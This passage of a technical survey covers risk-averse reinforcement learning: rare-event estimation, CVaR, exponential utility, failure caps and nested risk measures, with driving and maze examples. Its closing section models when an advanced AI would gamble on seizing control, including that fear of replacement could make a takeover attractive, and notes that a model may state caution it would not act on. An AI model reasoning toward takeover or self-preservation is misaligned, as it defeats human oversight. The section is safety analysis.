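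Improving a policy is harder than measuring one. The best way to sample crashes depends on the policy, which changes as it improves. Lam and Meesena show that re-tuning the sampling at every step does not fully solve this, because crash probabilities can change exponentially from one policy to another. In their example, an algorithm estimates an extreme quantile of a normal distribution, a value that the variable very rarely exceeds. When the algorithm started too low, small steps made hardly any progress and large ones far overshot the target. When it started high enough, it converged, provided it also used a good sampling scheme. Without one, it needed 10,000 times as many samples per step to be equally stable.

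For a car, this favours starting from a cautious policy and relaxing it gradually. Knox and colleagues suggested starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, which fits this result better than their other suggestion of starting with a small crash penalty. However, Lam and Meesena studied applications to investment portfolios and image classification, not driving.

### Tail averages and extrapolation

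Estimating a criterion that focuses on bad outcomes takes even more data than estimating the mean. One such criterion, conditional value at risk (CVaR), is the average return over the worst fraction of runs. If returns are normally distributed, estimating the average of the worst 5% as precisely as the mean takes about six times as many runs. It takes about 21 times as many for the worst 1% and about 140 times as many for the worst 0.1%.

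The car that crashes once per million trips shows the same effect. All its crashes fall within the worst 5% of trips, so each crash counts 20 times as much in the average of those trips as in the overall mean. Any error in the crash rate therefore also has 20 times the effect, and estimating the worst-5% average as precisely as the mean takes 400 times as many trips. If the sample contains no crash, both averages are estimated as 1, and the more cautious criterion offers no protection.

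Extreme value theory tries to get more out of the available data by using moderately bad outcomes to estimate very bad ones. In the peaks-over-threshold method, the analyst chooses a high threshold $u$ and fits a curve to the losses $X$ above it:

$$P(X > x) \approx P(X > u)\left(1 + \frac{\xi\,(x-u)}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}.$$

Here $\sigma$ sets the scale and $\xi$ sets how heavy the tail is. The formula comes from a theorem that losses above a high enough threshold approximately follow this curve for a wide class of distributions.

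Suppose 500 of 10,000 simulated runs lose more than 10, and the fit gives $\sigma = 5$ and $\xi = 0.25$. The probability of losing more than 100 is then about one in 18,000, although probably none of the runs lost that much. But with 500 observations, $\xi$ could easily be off by 0.1. At 0.15 the probability is about one in 120,000, and at 0.35 about one in 5,900. A higher threshold makes the formula more accurate but leaves fewer losses for the fit.

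*Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (Pérez Mendoza and Godin, 2026) uses this method to train neural networks. An earlier version recalculated the estimate after a small change to each policy parameter in turn, which is impractical for a network with many parameters. The paper's version calculates all the derivatives at once. At each training step, the algorithm uses a statistical test to try to find a threshold above which the curve fits acceptably. If there is none, it uses the ordinary average of the worst losses. In the paper's experiments, networks trained to hedge financial losses behaved much like conventionally trained ones in normal markets but lost less in extreme scenarios.

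Extrapolating means assuming that catastrophes are larger versions of the losses already in the data. Large market losses often are, and some car crashes may be too, since reacting slightly later can turn a near miss into a collision. But the Cruise car pulling over with a pedestrian underneath it was a different kind of event, which no curve fitted to hard-braking data would have predicted.

### When the probability itself is unknown

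In the driving task of Löhr and colleagues, each of the three hazard cells on the direct route has a crash probability of 0.1. The agent does not know this probability and plans from a fixed dataset with a limited number of observations of each cell. With three observations per cell, there is a 39% chance that the data contain no crashes in any of the three cells. The usual estimate, crashes divided by observations, is then 0 for each cell, so the direct route appears safe.

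Löhr and colleagues compared three agents. The first maximised expected reward using the point estimates, and always took the direct route. The second used the same estimates but minimised the CVaR of its losses. It was no safer while the hazards were under-observed, because a crash with an estimated probability of 0 doesn't affect CVaR. The third replaced each point estimate with a credal set, which is a set of probabilities that are all plausible given the data. It minimised CVaR under the worst of these, and never crashed.

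To build the set, the agent keeps every crash probability that explains the data at least a fraction $\alpha$ as well as the best-fitting one does. After $k$ observations without a crash, these are the values of $p$ for which

$$(1-p)^k \ge \alpha.$$

With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $k = 3$, the set runs from 0 to 63%. For large $k$, its upper end is about $3/k$, which is the rule of three again.

The agent's perfect record has two causes. While data are scarce, it avoids the direct route because the crash probability might be high. Once it knows the probability well, it still avoids the route because CVaR gives crashes so much weight. A risk-neutral agent that maximised its expected return under the worst plausible probability would avoid the route only at first. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and a crash in a tenth of its observations, it would switch to the direct route after roughly 170 observations per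 cell, because that route has the higher expected return.

An expected-return agent can also allow for ignorance without considering the worst case. If it starts by treating all crash probabilities between 0 and 1 as equally likely, its estimate after $k$ safe observations is $1/(k+2)$ instead of 0. With three safe observations per cell, the estimate is 20% and the direct route is worth about 11, so the agent takes the detour, which is worth 14. It prefers the direct route only after about five safe observations per cell. This agent still maximises expected return, so the first agent's recklessness came from its estimate of 0. However, the new agent's decisions depend on its starting assumption, especially when data are scarce.

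Credal sets also require judgement, since someone has to choose $\alpha$. They protect the agent only where it knows it has little data. In this task, the dataset covers the ordinary cells well, and the agent can see which cells it has rarely observed. But a car that mistakes a new hazard for a familiar situation will have a narrow set around the wrong probability. An agent that avoids every poorly known road also gathers no more data about those roads, so it may keep taking a long detour around a safe one.

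## Objectives that give bad outcomes more weight

An agent may know every probability exactly and still accept a risk that its designer would refuse. If the designer has checked the rewards and does not want to change them, the remaining option is to replace the expectation with an objective that gives bad outcomes more weight. The table compares four such objectives with expected return on the two-state example. Always playing safe scores 0 under all of them.

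| Objective | Policy | Score | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected return | Take the risk at every step | 0.917 | Follows this policy |
| Exponential utility, risk parameter 0.1 | Take the risk once, then play safe | −47.59 | Always plays safe |
| CVaR, worst 5% of runs | Take the risk at every step | −70.8 | Always plays safe |
| Worst case | Take the risk at every step | −89 | Always plays safe |
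| Expected return with at most a 1% chance of catastrophe | Take the risk once, then play safe | 0.1 | Follows this policy |

All four alternatives prevent the agent from continuing to take the risk indefinitely. The choices they produce differ much more when the catastrophe is rarer or when no action is completely safe.

### Exponential utility

An agent with exponential utility assigns a return $G$ the utility $-e^{-\theta G}$, where a larger $\theta$ means more risk aversion. The certainty equivalent is

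$$-\frac{1}{\theta}\ln \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-\theta G}\right].$$

When $\theta$ is small, the objective is roughly the mean return minus $\theta/2$ times the variance. Large losses count for much more than this approximation implies, because the exponential grows so fast.

Applied to a whole discounted return, this utility made the agent in the two-state example play safe for 37 steps and then take the risk for ever. Thoppe and colleagues avoid such changes of policy with a recursion that Porteus published in 1975, which applies the certainty equivalent at each step:

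$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) - \frac{\gamma}{\theta}\ln \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, e^{-\theta V(s')}.$$

Here $V(s')$ is the highest $Q$-value in the next state. After a risky action, the next state is worth 0 with probability 0.99, because the agent plays safe from then on, and −100 with probability 0.01. With $\theta = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the risky action is therefore worth

$$1 - 9\ln\left(0.99 + 0.01\,e^{10}\right) \approx -47.59.$$

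Since $e^{10}$ is about 22,000, the catastrophe contributes 220 to the sum inside the logarithm, and the ordinary outcome contributes 0.99. This agent would need a reward of 48.6 to take a risk that an expected-return agent would take for 0.9. For a reward of 1, it would take the risk only if the probability of catastrophe were at most about one in 187,000.

In this example, the agent plays safe for any $\theta$ above about 0.002, so the decision does not depend much on the exact value. $\theta$ matters much more when the possible harm is larger. If the bad state gave a reward of −100 per step, its value would be −1,000, and an agent with $\theta = 0.1$ would refuse the reward of 1 even if the probability of catastrophe were one in $10^{40}$.

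The objective can also be less cautious than expected return. Suppose every road carries some risk of that −1,000. One road has a 1% risk and no reward, and the other has a 10% risk and a reward of 30. An expected-return agent takes the road with the 1% risk, because the other road's extra risk lowers its expected return by 81. For the exponential agent, the catastrophe dominates the sum on both roads, so its score depends on the logarithm of the probability. Multiplying the risk by ten lowers that score by only $9 \ln 10 \approx 21$, which is less than the reward of 30, so the agent takes the road with the 10% risk. A designer therefore has to choose $\theta$ to suit the largest loss the agent may face, and a value that produces sensible caution about delays may be useless for crashes.

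Learning is also harder than in ordinary Q-learning. The average is inside a logarithm, so a single observed transition no longer gives an unbiased estimate of the quantity the agent is trying to learn. The algorithm that Thoppe and colleagues base on this recursion also keeps a running estimate of the average, which it updates faster than the values.

### Conditional value at risk

The conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level $\alpha$ is the average return over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of runs:

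$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha F^{-1}(u)\,du,$$

where $F^{-1}(u)$ is the return below which a fraction $u$ of runs fall. At $\alpha = 1$ this is the expected return, and as $\alpha$ approaches 0 it approaches the worst case.

If the agent in the two-state example always takes the risk, 4.9% of runs reach the bad state within the first five steps, with returns between −89 and −55. These runs and a few that reach it on the sixth step make up the worst 5%, and their average return, the CVaR, is −70.8. Taking the risk only once has a CVaR of −17, because catastrophes then make up a fifth of the worst 5% and the other runs return 1. The choice of level hardly matters in this example, since always taking the risk has a negative CVaR at every level below about 91%.

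For rarer catastrophes the level matters much more. Rigter, Duckworth and colleagues (2022), in *Planning for Risk-Aversion and Expected Value in MDPs*, use an equivalent definition in which an imaginary adversary changes the probabilities. For returns, it reads

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G) = \min_{\xi}\,\mathbb{E}[\xi G], \qquad 0 \le \xi \le \frac{1}{\alpha}, \quad \mathbb{E}[\xi] = 1.$$

The adversary multiplies the probability of each run by a factor $\xi$ to make the average as bad as possible, but no factor may exceed $1/\alpha$. At the 5% level this limit is 20, so the adversary can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million crash to at most 20 in a million.

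Suppose a trip earns a reward of 1 and a crash carries a penalty of 10,000. With one crash per million trips, the expected return is 0.99 and the CVaR at the 5% level is 0.80, so an agent maximising either one drives. The CVaR becomes negative, and the agent maximising it stays parked, only at a level below 1%. When a crash is the only bad outcome and is rarer than $\alpha$, switching from expected return to CVaR has practically the same effect as multiplying the crash penalty by $1/\alpha$. In that case, the switch doesn't help a designer who does not know how large the penalty should be, because the right level is just as hard to choose.

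If $\alpha$ were one in a million, the worst fraction would contain only crashes and the CVaR would be about −10,000. But estimating the average over so small a fraction takes far more data than estimating the mean, and the agent would ignore everything that happens on the other 999,999 trips in every million.

### Worst-case planning

Heger's minimax rule scores a policy by its worst run. If the agent takes the risk at every step in the two-state example, its worst run returns $1 - 90 = -89$, so a worst-case agent chooses the safe action. It does so only because the safe action has no risk. If the safe action also led to the bad state with a probability of one in a billion, the worst run under the safe policy would return −90, since the agent collects nothing before the catastrophe. The worst run under the risky policy would still return −89. A worst-case agent would therefore choose the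 1% risk at every step over the one-in-a-billion risk, because its worst run returns 1 more.

Every driving route could end in a fatal crash, so a worst-case planner chooses between routes by what happens before the crash. Majumdar and Pavone think a worst-case assessment can be justified for low-level tasks such as keeping a robot on a planned path. This makes sense if the disturbances have a known limit and some controller can withstand all of them, because the designer can then accept the worst case.

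### A cap on the probability of catastrophe

A designer can also keep the expected return and limit the probability of catastrophe:

$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad P_\pi(\text{ever reaching a catastrophic state}) \le \Delta.$$

With a cap of 1%, the agent in the two-state example takes the risk once, for a gain of $1 - 0.9 = 0.1$, and then plays safe forever. It takes the risk on the first step because discounting would shrink the same gain later.

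The agent has to remember that it has used up its allowance. If it has survived an action with failure probability $p$, the cap on its remaining risk is

$$\Delta' = \frac{\Delta - p}{1 - p},$$

which is 0 in this case. Brázdil and colleagues give an example with a cap of 60% and an action that fails half the time, which leaves a cap of 20% after a success. If the agent planned afresh after each step with the original 1%, it would take the risk every time and reach the bad state with probability 1.

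A cap is easier to explain to a regulator than a risk parameter and does not require putting a value on a death, but it has some odd consequences. With a cap of 0.5%, the best policy in the two-state example is to toss a fair coin and take the risk once if it lands heads. Brázdil and colleagues allow such randomised policies because these can achieve more than deterministic ones. If the reward does not penalise the catastrophe, an agent also has no reason to leave any of its allowance unused, and will use a 1% allowance to save a few seconds when it has no better option.

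The cap also treats all catastrophes alike. Majumdar and Pavone consider such limits suitable for events that either happen or do not, such as a collision, but unsuitable when the size of the loss matters. If the cap allows a car to collide on at most one trip in a million, braking to make an unavoidable collision less severe does not help the car meet it.

### Majumdar and Pavone's axioms

Majumdar and Pavone wanted to narrow the choice of objective by asking which ones are reasonable at all. They propose six conditions for the deposit that their imaginary agency demands from a robot's owner:

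- Monotonicity: a robot that costs at least as much as another in every circumstance needs at least as large a deposit.
- Translation invariance: a certain extra cost raises the deposit by exactly that cost.
- Positive homogeneity: doubling every cost doubles the deposit.
- Subadditivity: two robots together need no more than the sum of their separate deposits.
- Comonotone additivity: there is no discount for two robots whose costs always rise and fall together.
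- Law invariance: the deposit depends only on how probable each cost is.

| Objective | Conditions it violates |
|---|---|
| Expected cost, CVaR and worst case | None |
| Value at risk | Subadditivity |
| Exponential utility | Positive homogeneity, subadditivity, comonotone additivity |
| Mean plus variance | Monotonicity, positive homogeneity, subadditivity, comonotone additivity |

(Majumdar and Pavone write that mean plus variance violates translation invariance too, but a certain extra cost leaves the variance unchanged and so raises the total by exactly that cost.)

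Value at risk is the smallest cost that a robot exceeds with at most a given probability. Suppose two robots each have an independent 4% chance of a failure that costs 100. At the 5% level, the value at risk is 0 for each robot. The chance that at least one fails is 7.8%, so the value at risk for the pair is 100, which is more than the sum of the separate values. Value at risk also doesn't reflect how bad the worst outcomes are. In an example by Majumdar and Pavone, one option costs 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and another costs 1, 1.99 or ten billion with the same probabilities. At the 30% level, the value at risk is 2 for the first option and 1.99 for the second, so minimising it means choosing the option that may cost ten billion.

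Penalising variance can make an agent prefer an option that is never better and sometimes worse. If a robot's cost is 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability, its mean plus variance is 3.75. Raising the lowest cost from 1 to 2 reduces this to about 3.44, because the costs are closer together. A robot that minimises mean plus variance would therefore choose the option with the higher average cost.

The axioms rule out these mistakes, but they do not show that an agent should be risk-averse. The objectives that satisfy all six axioms are the weighted averages of CVaRs at different levels, which Majumdar and Pavone call distortion risk metrics. These range from expected cost to worst-case cost, so a risk-neutral agent also satisfies all six.

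Positive homogeneity is also doubtful when catastrophes are possible. Majumdar and Pavone defend it on the grounds that multiplying all costs by the same number just changes the currency. But the condition also applies when the stakes themselves grow, so an agent that accepts a gamble over cents must accept the same gamble over millions, even if losing would ruin its owner. An agent with exponential utility violates the condition because it becomes more cautious as the stakes rise, which is often what people want from risk aversion.

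### Plans that the agent abandons

A CVaR agent can choose a plan and later switch to another, even if the original plan allowed for everything it has learned since. Suppose a car ranks its plans by their average return over the worst 20% of runs. It has a 10% chance of meeting a traffic jam and getting a return of 0. Otherwise it reaches a junction, where it can take a steady road that returns 4 or a fast road that has a 90% chance of returning 10 and a 10% chance of returning 0.

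| When the car compares the roads | Steady road | Fast road |
|---|---|---|
| Before it leaves | 2 | 0.5 |
| At the junction | 4 | 5 |

Before leaving, the car plans to take the steady road. Traffic jams make up half of the worst 20% of runs, and on the fast road nearly all the rest return 0. At the junction, the car has avoided the jam. The worst 20% of the remaining runs on the fast road now contain as many returns of 10 as of 0, so the car takes the fast road. It therefore follows a plan that it scored at 0.5 before leaving, although it could have followed one that it scored at 2. This is called time inconsistency, and Buchak's agent showed the same fault in the Allais choices.

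The car can keep to its original plan if it changes the level at the junction. The runs without a jam have a total probability of 90% but make up only 10 percentage points of the original tail, so the right level at the junction is $0.1/0.9$, or about 11%. At that level the fast road scores 1 and the steady road scores 4. The method that Rigter and colleagues build on tracks this changing level by adding it to the state as an extra variable. The agent then follows the plan that is best when judged from the start, but its attitude to risk at any junction depends on which bad outcomes it has already avoided.

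Majumdar and Pavone consider it irrational for a decision to depend on events that can no longer happen. They also describe a problem in which a plan meets a CVaR limit in every state the first step can lead to, but fails the same limit at the start. This cannot happen with a limit on expected return, because the expected return at the start is the average of the expected returns in the states that follow.

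### Nested risk measures

A nested risk measure avoids these reversals by assessing risk one step at a time. Ruszczyński and Zhang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation*, call a measure time-consistent if it obeys the following rule. When two plans cost the same now, and one is at least as good as the other from the next step on whatever happens, that plan must also be at least as good now. Under mild conditions, every time-consistent measure of the costs $Z_1, \dots, Z_H$ has the form

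$$Z_1 + \rho_1\Bigl(Z_2 + \rho_2\bigl(Z_3 + \cdots + \rho_{H-1}(Z_H)\cdots\bigr)\Bigr),$$

where each $\rho_h$ assesses the risk of a single step. If every $\rho_h$ is an expectation, this is the ordinary expected cost. An agent can work backwards through the formula as it does through Bellman's equation, and it needs no memory beyond the current state.

When the car applies CVaR at the 20% level to each step, it values the fast road at 5 at the junction and chooses it. Before it leaves, it therefore faces a 10% chance of 0 and a 90% chance of 5, which it values at 2.5. It plans to take the fast road and does so, but the average of the worst 20% of whole trips is still only 0.5, the lower of the two original scores. The nested measure makes the car consistent by changing its aim, and the score of 2.5 is no longer the average of its worst 20% of trips. Majumdar and Pavone recommend nested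 measures for sequential decisions and acknowledge that they are harder to interpret.

Nesting can also make an agent extremely cautious, because the adversary can change the probabilities again at each step. Suppose a crash requires three failures in a row, each with a probability of 1%, so its probability is one in a million. A CVaR of the whole trip at the 5% level treats this as at most 20 in a million. The nested version raises the probability of each failure to 20%, which makes the crash probability 0.8%, or 8,000 times the true value. The extra weight can therefore exceed the limit of $1/\alpha$, but it depends on how many steps the designer happens to divide the accident into.

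Ruszczyński and Zhang propose a milder measure that is easier to learn. The agent draws a small number $N$ of possible next states and uses the worst of them. If it draws two in the two-state example, the chance that at least one is the bad state is 1.99%. Taking the risk once is then worth $1 - 0.9 \times 1.99 \approx -0.79$, so the agent plays safe. Each small sample gives an unbiased estimate of this measure, but the agent must be able to try the same action several times from the same state, which is possible in a simulator but not on a road.

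Caution over many steps also weakens Ruszczyński and Zhang's guarantee on learning. The guarantee limits the agent's total loss relative to the best policy while it learns, and this limit grows in proportion to $N^{H-1}$, where $N$ is the number of draws and $H$ is the number of steps. With two draws and 20 steps, the factor is about 524,000. Actual learning may be much faster, since this is an upper bound, but they cite a proof that, for exponential utility, some exponential growth with the number of steps is unavoidable.

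### What caution costs on the road

Rigter and colleagues measured how much time caution adds to a simulated car's journey across Los Angeles. They took motorway journey times from 263 traffic sensors and made severe delays more likely by raising the probability of the slowest times by up to 10 percentage points before rescaling. They then ran each policy 20,000 times. The table gives journey times in minutes.

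| What the planner minimised | Average of all journeys | Average of the worst 20% | Average of the worst 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected time | 120 | 218 | 316 |
| CVaR at the 20% level | 133 | 172 | – |
| CVaR at the 2% level | 164 | – | 211 |

At the 20% level, the car takes 13 minutes longer on an average journey to save 46 minutes on an average bad one. Someone with a plane to catch might well accept that. At the 2% level, it takes 44 minutes longer on average to save 105 minutes on the worst journeys. Over 50 journeys, that adds about 2,200 minutes to save less than two hours on the worst of them. Minimising expected time is clearly better for a daily commute, where lost minutes add up. The experiment involves only delays, so it does not show how much time a planner should give up to avoid injuries.

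Optimising CVaR can worsen average performance more than necessary. CVaR depends only on the worst runs, so policies with the same CVaR can have very different averages. In an example from Rigter and colleagues, one branch has a probability of 10% and a cost of 10, so it alone makes up the tail at the 10% level. On the other branch, the CVaR stays at 10 whatever the agent does, as long as the cost is certain not to exceed 10. The leading earlier method minimised the worst case on that branch, although caution was no longer needed. Rigter and colleagues choose the policy with the lowest expected cost among those with the best CVaR.

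This saves the car only about three minutes per journey, but it matters more in a stock-control problem. A shop that plans to maximise expected profit makes 164 on average but loses 16 on average in the worst 2% of runs. Both CVaR methods turn that loss into a profit of about 13. The earlier method lowers the average profit to 114, while the new one lowers it only to 150. The new method takes about two and a half times as much computation in this problem and 5% to 30% more in the other three.

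Rigter and colleagues also tested a betting game that starts with 5 units of money and has ten rounds. The agent wins its stake with probability 0.7, wins ten times its stake with probability 0.05 and otherwise loses it. At the 2% level, the CVaR agent never bets and always finishes with 5. An agent that maximises expected money finishes with about 42 on average, but with nothing in the worst 2% of runs. Refusing to bet may be wise if the 5 units are all that someone has to live on, but it is a poor decision if they are spare change. The agent cannot work out which is true from the CVaR level alone.

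### Tests of failure caps

Brázdil and colleagues tested their cap on a simulated robot in a maze. The robot collects gold and loses a little reward for each move, and some cells contain traps that may destroy it. Their program, RAlph, searches ahead through possible moves and uses estimates of future reward and risk learned from earlier attempts. At each step it chooses actions so that the estimated risk stays within the cap. The table gives averages over 1,000 runs.

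| Maze | Cap on destruction | Average payoff | Robots destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 3 cells | 0% | 40.0 | 0% |
| | 10% | 46.8 | 9.4% |
| | 25% | 52.4 | 19.6% |
| 3 × 5 cells | 0% | 61.0 | 0% |
| | 10% | 65.8 | 7.5% |
| | None | 70.1 | 13.6% |
| 5 × 5 cells | 0% | 1,270 | 0% |
| | 10% | 1,311 | 6.2% |
| | None | 1,276 | 11.0% |

In the 3 × 5 maze, complete safety reduces the payoff by 13%. The 5 × 5 maze has over six million states because the program must track each piece of gold. In that maze, the robot's payoff was lower without a cap than with a cap of 10%. A robot without a cap may do anything that a capped robot may do, so its best policy must have at least as high a payoff. The search evidently did not find that policy. Brázdil and colleagues observe that the cap makes the program explore fewer states, which can help it find a good route when the risky routes are poor.

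RAlph stayed within its risk cap in two tests where RAMCP, an earlier search method that uses no learned estimates, did not. In a maze of 5 × 8 cells with a cap of 0%, RAMCP lost 65% of its robots and earned 93 on average, while RAlph lost none and earned 281. In a task where an agent gains and loses wealth at random, with a 5% cap on the risk of ruin, RAMCP went bankrupt in 23% of runs and RAlph in 3.5%. Both had the same limit on computing time, and RAMCP might do better with more. Still, any such cap limits only the agent's estimated risk, and if the estimate is poor, the actual risk can be many times higher. RAlph offers no formal guarantee either.

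Requiring absolute safety can also lead to strange behaviour. In one maze, random disturbances sometimes push the robot sideways, so moving directly towards the gold risks being pushed into a trap. With a cap of 0%, RAlph learned to drive in circles until a disturbance pushed it past the danger. The circling adds only a few moves in the maze, but a car that waited like this at a busy junction would endanger others.

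### Learning from the worst runs

Rigter and colleagues gave their planner the true probabilities. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Chow and colleagues, 2022) describes another difficulty for agents that have to learn by trial and error instead. A standard way to train a CVaR agent is to run many episodes, keep the worst few per cent and adjust the policy to improve those, so the agent never learns from its successes.

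Suppose an agent early in training makes 100 attempts at a maze and reaches the goal in ten of them by a long, safe path. Training at the 5% level uses only the five worst attempts. All five are failures, so they do not show that the long path works. If the failures all have the same return, they also do not show which attempt came closest to succeeding, and the policy may stop improving. An agent that maximises expected return learns from all 100 attempts and would find the path.

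Greenberg and colleagues start training with all the episodes and only gradually narrow the selection towards the worst ones. They also make difficult conditions more frequent, so that the agent sees enough of them while still learning from attempts that went well. This helps distinguish bad results caused by difficult situations from those caused by bad decisions, which selection by return mixes together. For example, a driving agent needs to see what happens when the car in front stops suddenly, both when it crashes and when it has left enough room. They report better results in the tail than standard CVaR training on a maze, a driving simulation and a resource-allocation task, including cases where the standard method failed completely.

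*Beyond Expected Values* applies CVaR to tree search, in which a program simulates many possible futures before it chooses each action. Ordinary tree search stores only the average result of each action, so it cannot distinguish a guaranteed 5 from an even chance of 10 or 0. The paper's two algorithms instead store an approximate distribution of results and choose actions by the CVaR of that distribution.

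The tests cover five simulated tasks, including a road network and a maze with a guard on the short path. Both algorithms had better lower-tail returns and fewer catastrophes than ordinary tree search, which remained competitive on average return. This comparison favours the new algorithms, because the baselines were trying to maximise the average, and the tasks were designed so that the action with the best average differs from the one with the best CVaR. The results show that the algorithms can pursue their objective, but showing that they do so better than other CVaR planners would require a comparison with those planners. The algorithms also plan with a nested CVaR, while the tests measure the CVaR of whole runs, and the two can favour different actions, as in the example of the car at the junction.

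The algorithms save memory by rounding or merging results when they store a distribution, which introduces further error. The error in the CVaR can be up to $1/\alpha$ times as large as the error in the stored distribution. At the 5% level it can be 20 times as large, so planning for rare outcomes requires storing them more precisely.

### Risk aversion in language models

An advanced AI system that wants resources for its own purposes might cooperate with people in return for a modest but secure share, or it might try to seize control. In June 2026, Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, proposed that developers should make AI systems risk-averse in resources, so that the systems would find a gamble on takeover unattractive.

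Diminishing returns to resources could make an AI system less willing to gamble on a takeover. Suppose cooperation gives the system 1 unit of resources for certain, a successful takeover gives it $10^{30}$ units, and a failed one gives it nothing. If its utility is proportional to resources, it attempts a takeover even with a one-in-a-billion chance of success. If its utility from $x$ units is $1 - e^{-x}$, then 1 unit gives it 63% of the maximum possible utility, so it cooperates unless its chance of success exceeds 63%, however many resources a takeover would bring. If cooperation gives it 3 units instead, this threshold rises to 95%.

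The argument depends on the offer as much as on the risk aversion. A system that expects nothing from cooperation loses nothing if a takeover fails, so any chance of success makes one worth attempting. If a system trusts people to pay the 1 unit only half the time, the chance of success needed to justify an attempt falls from 63% to 32%. A system that expects its developers to replace it may regard control as the safer option, so more risk aversion could make a takeover more likely.

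Risk aversion may also make a system less useful. A company that asks for advice on a thousand small investments usually wants the highest expected profit. The system would have to be risk-averse about its own resources but not about its users' money, and training may not fully separate the two.

It is also hard to know what a system has learned from training on small gambles. An agent with utility $1 - e^{-x}$ and one with utility $\ln(1 + x)$ both value an even chance of 0.1 units or nothing at about 0.0488 units, so a test with stakes of that size would hardly distinguish them. When the prize is $10^{30}$ units, the agent with logarithmic utility would give up one guaranteed unit for about a 1% chance of winning, while the other would require about 63%. Risk aversion at low stakes therefore does not determine behaviour at high stakes, even for an agent that follows a utility function exactly.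 A language model may instead have learned to refuse gambles that are worded like those in its training. Developers can ask it only hypothetical questions about larger stakes, and a model that describes a cautious choice might not make one if it had a real opportunity.
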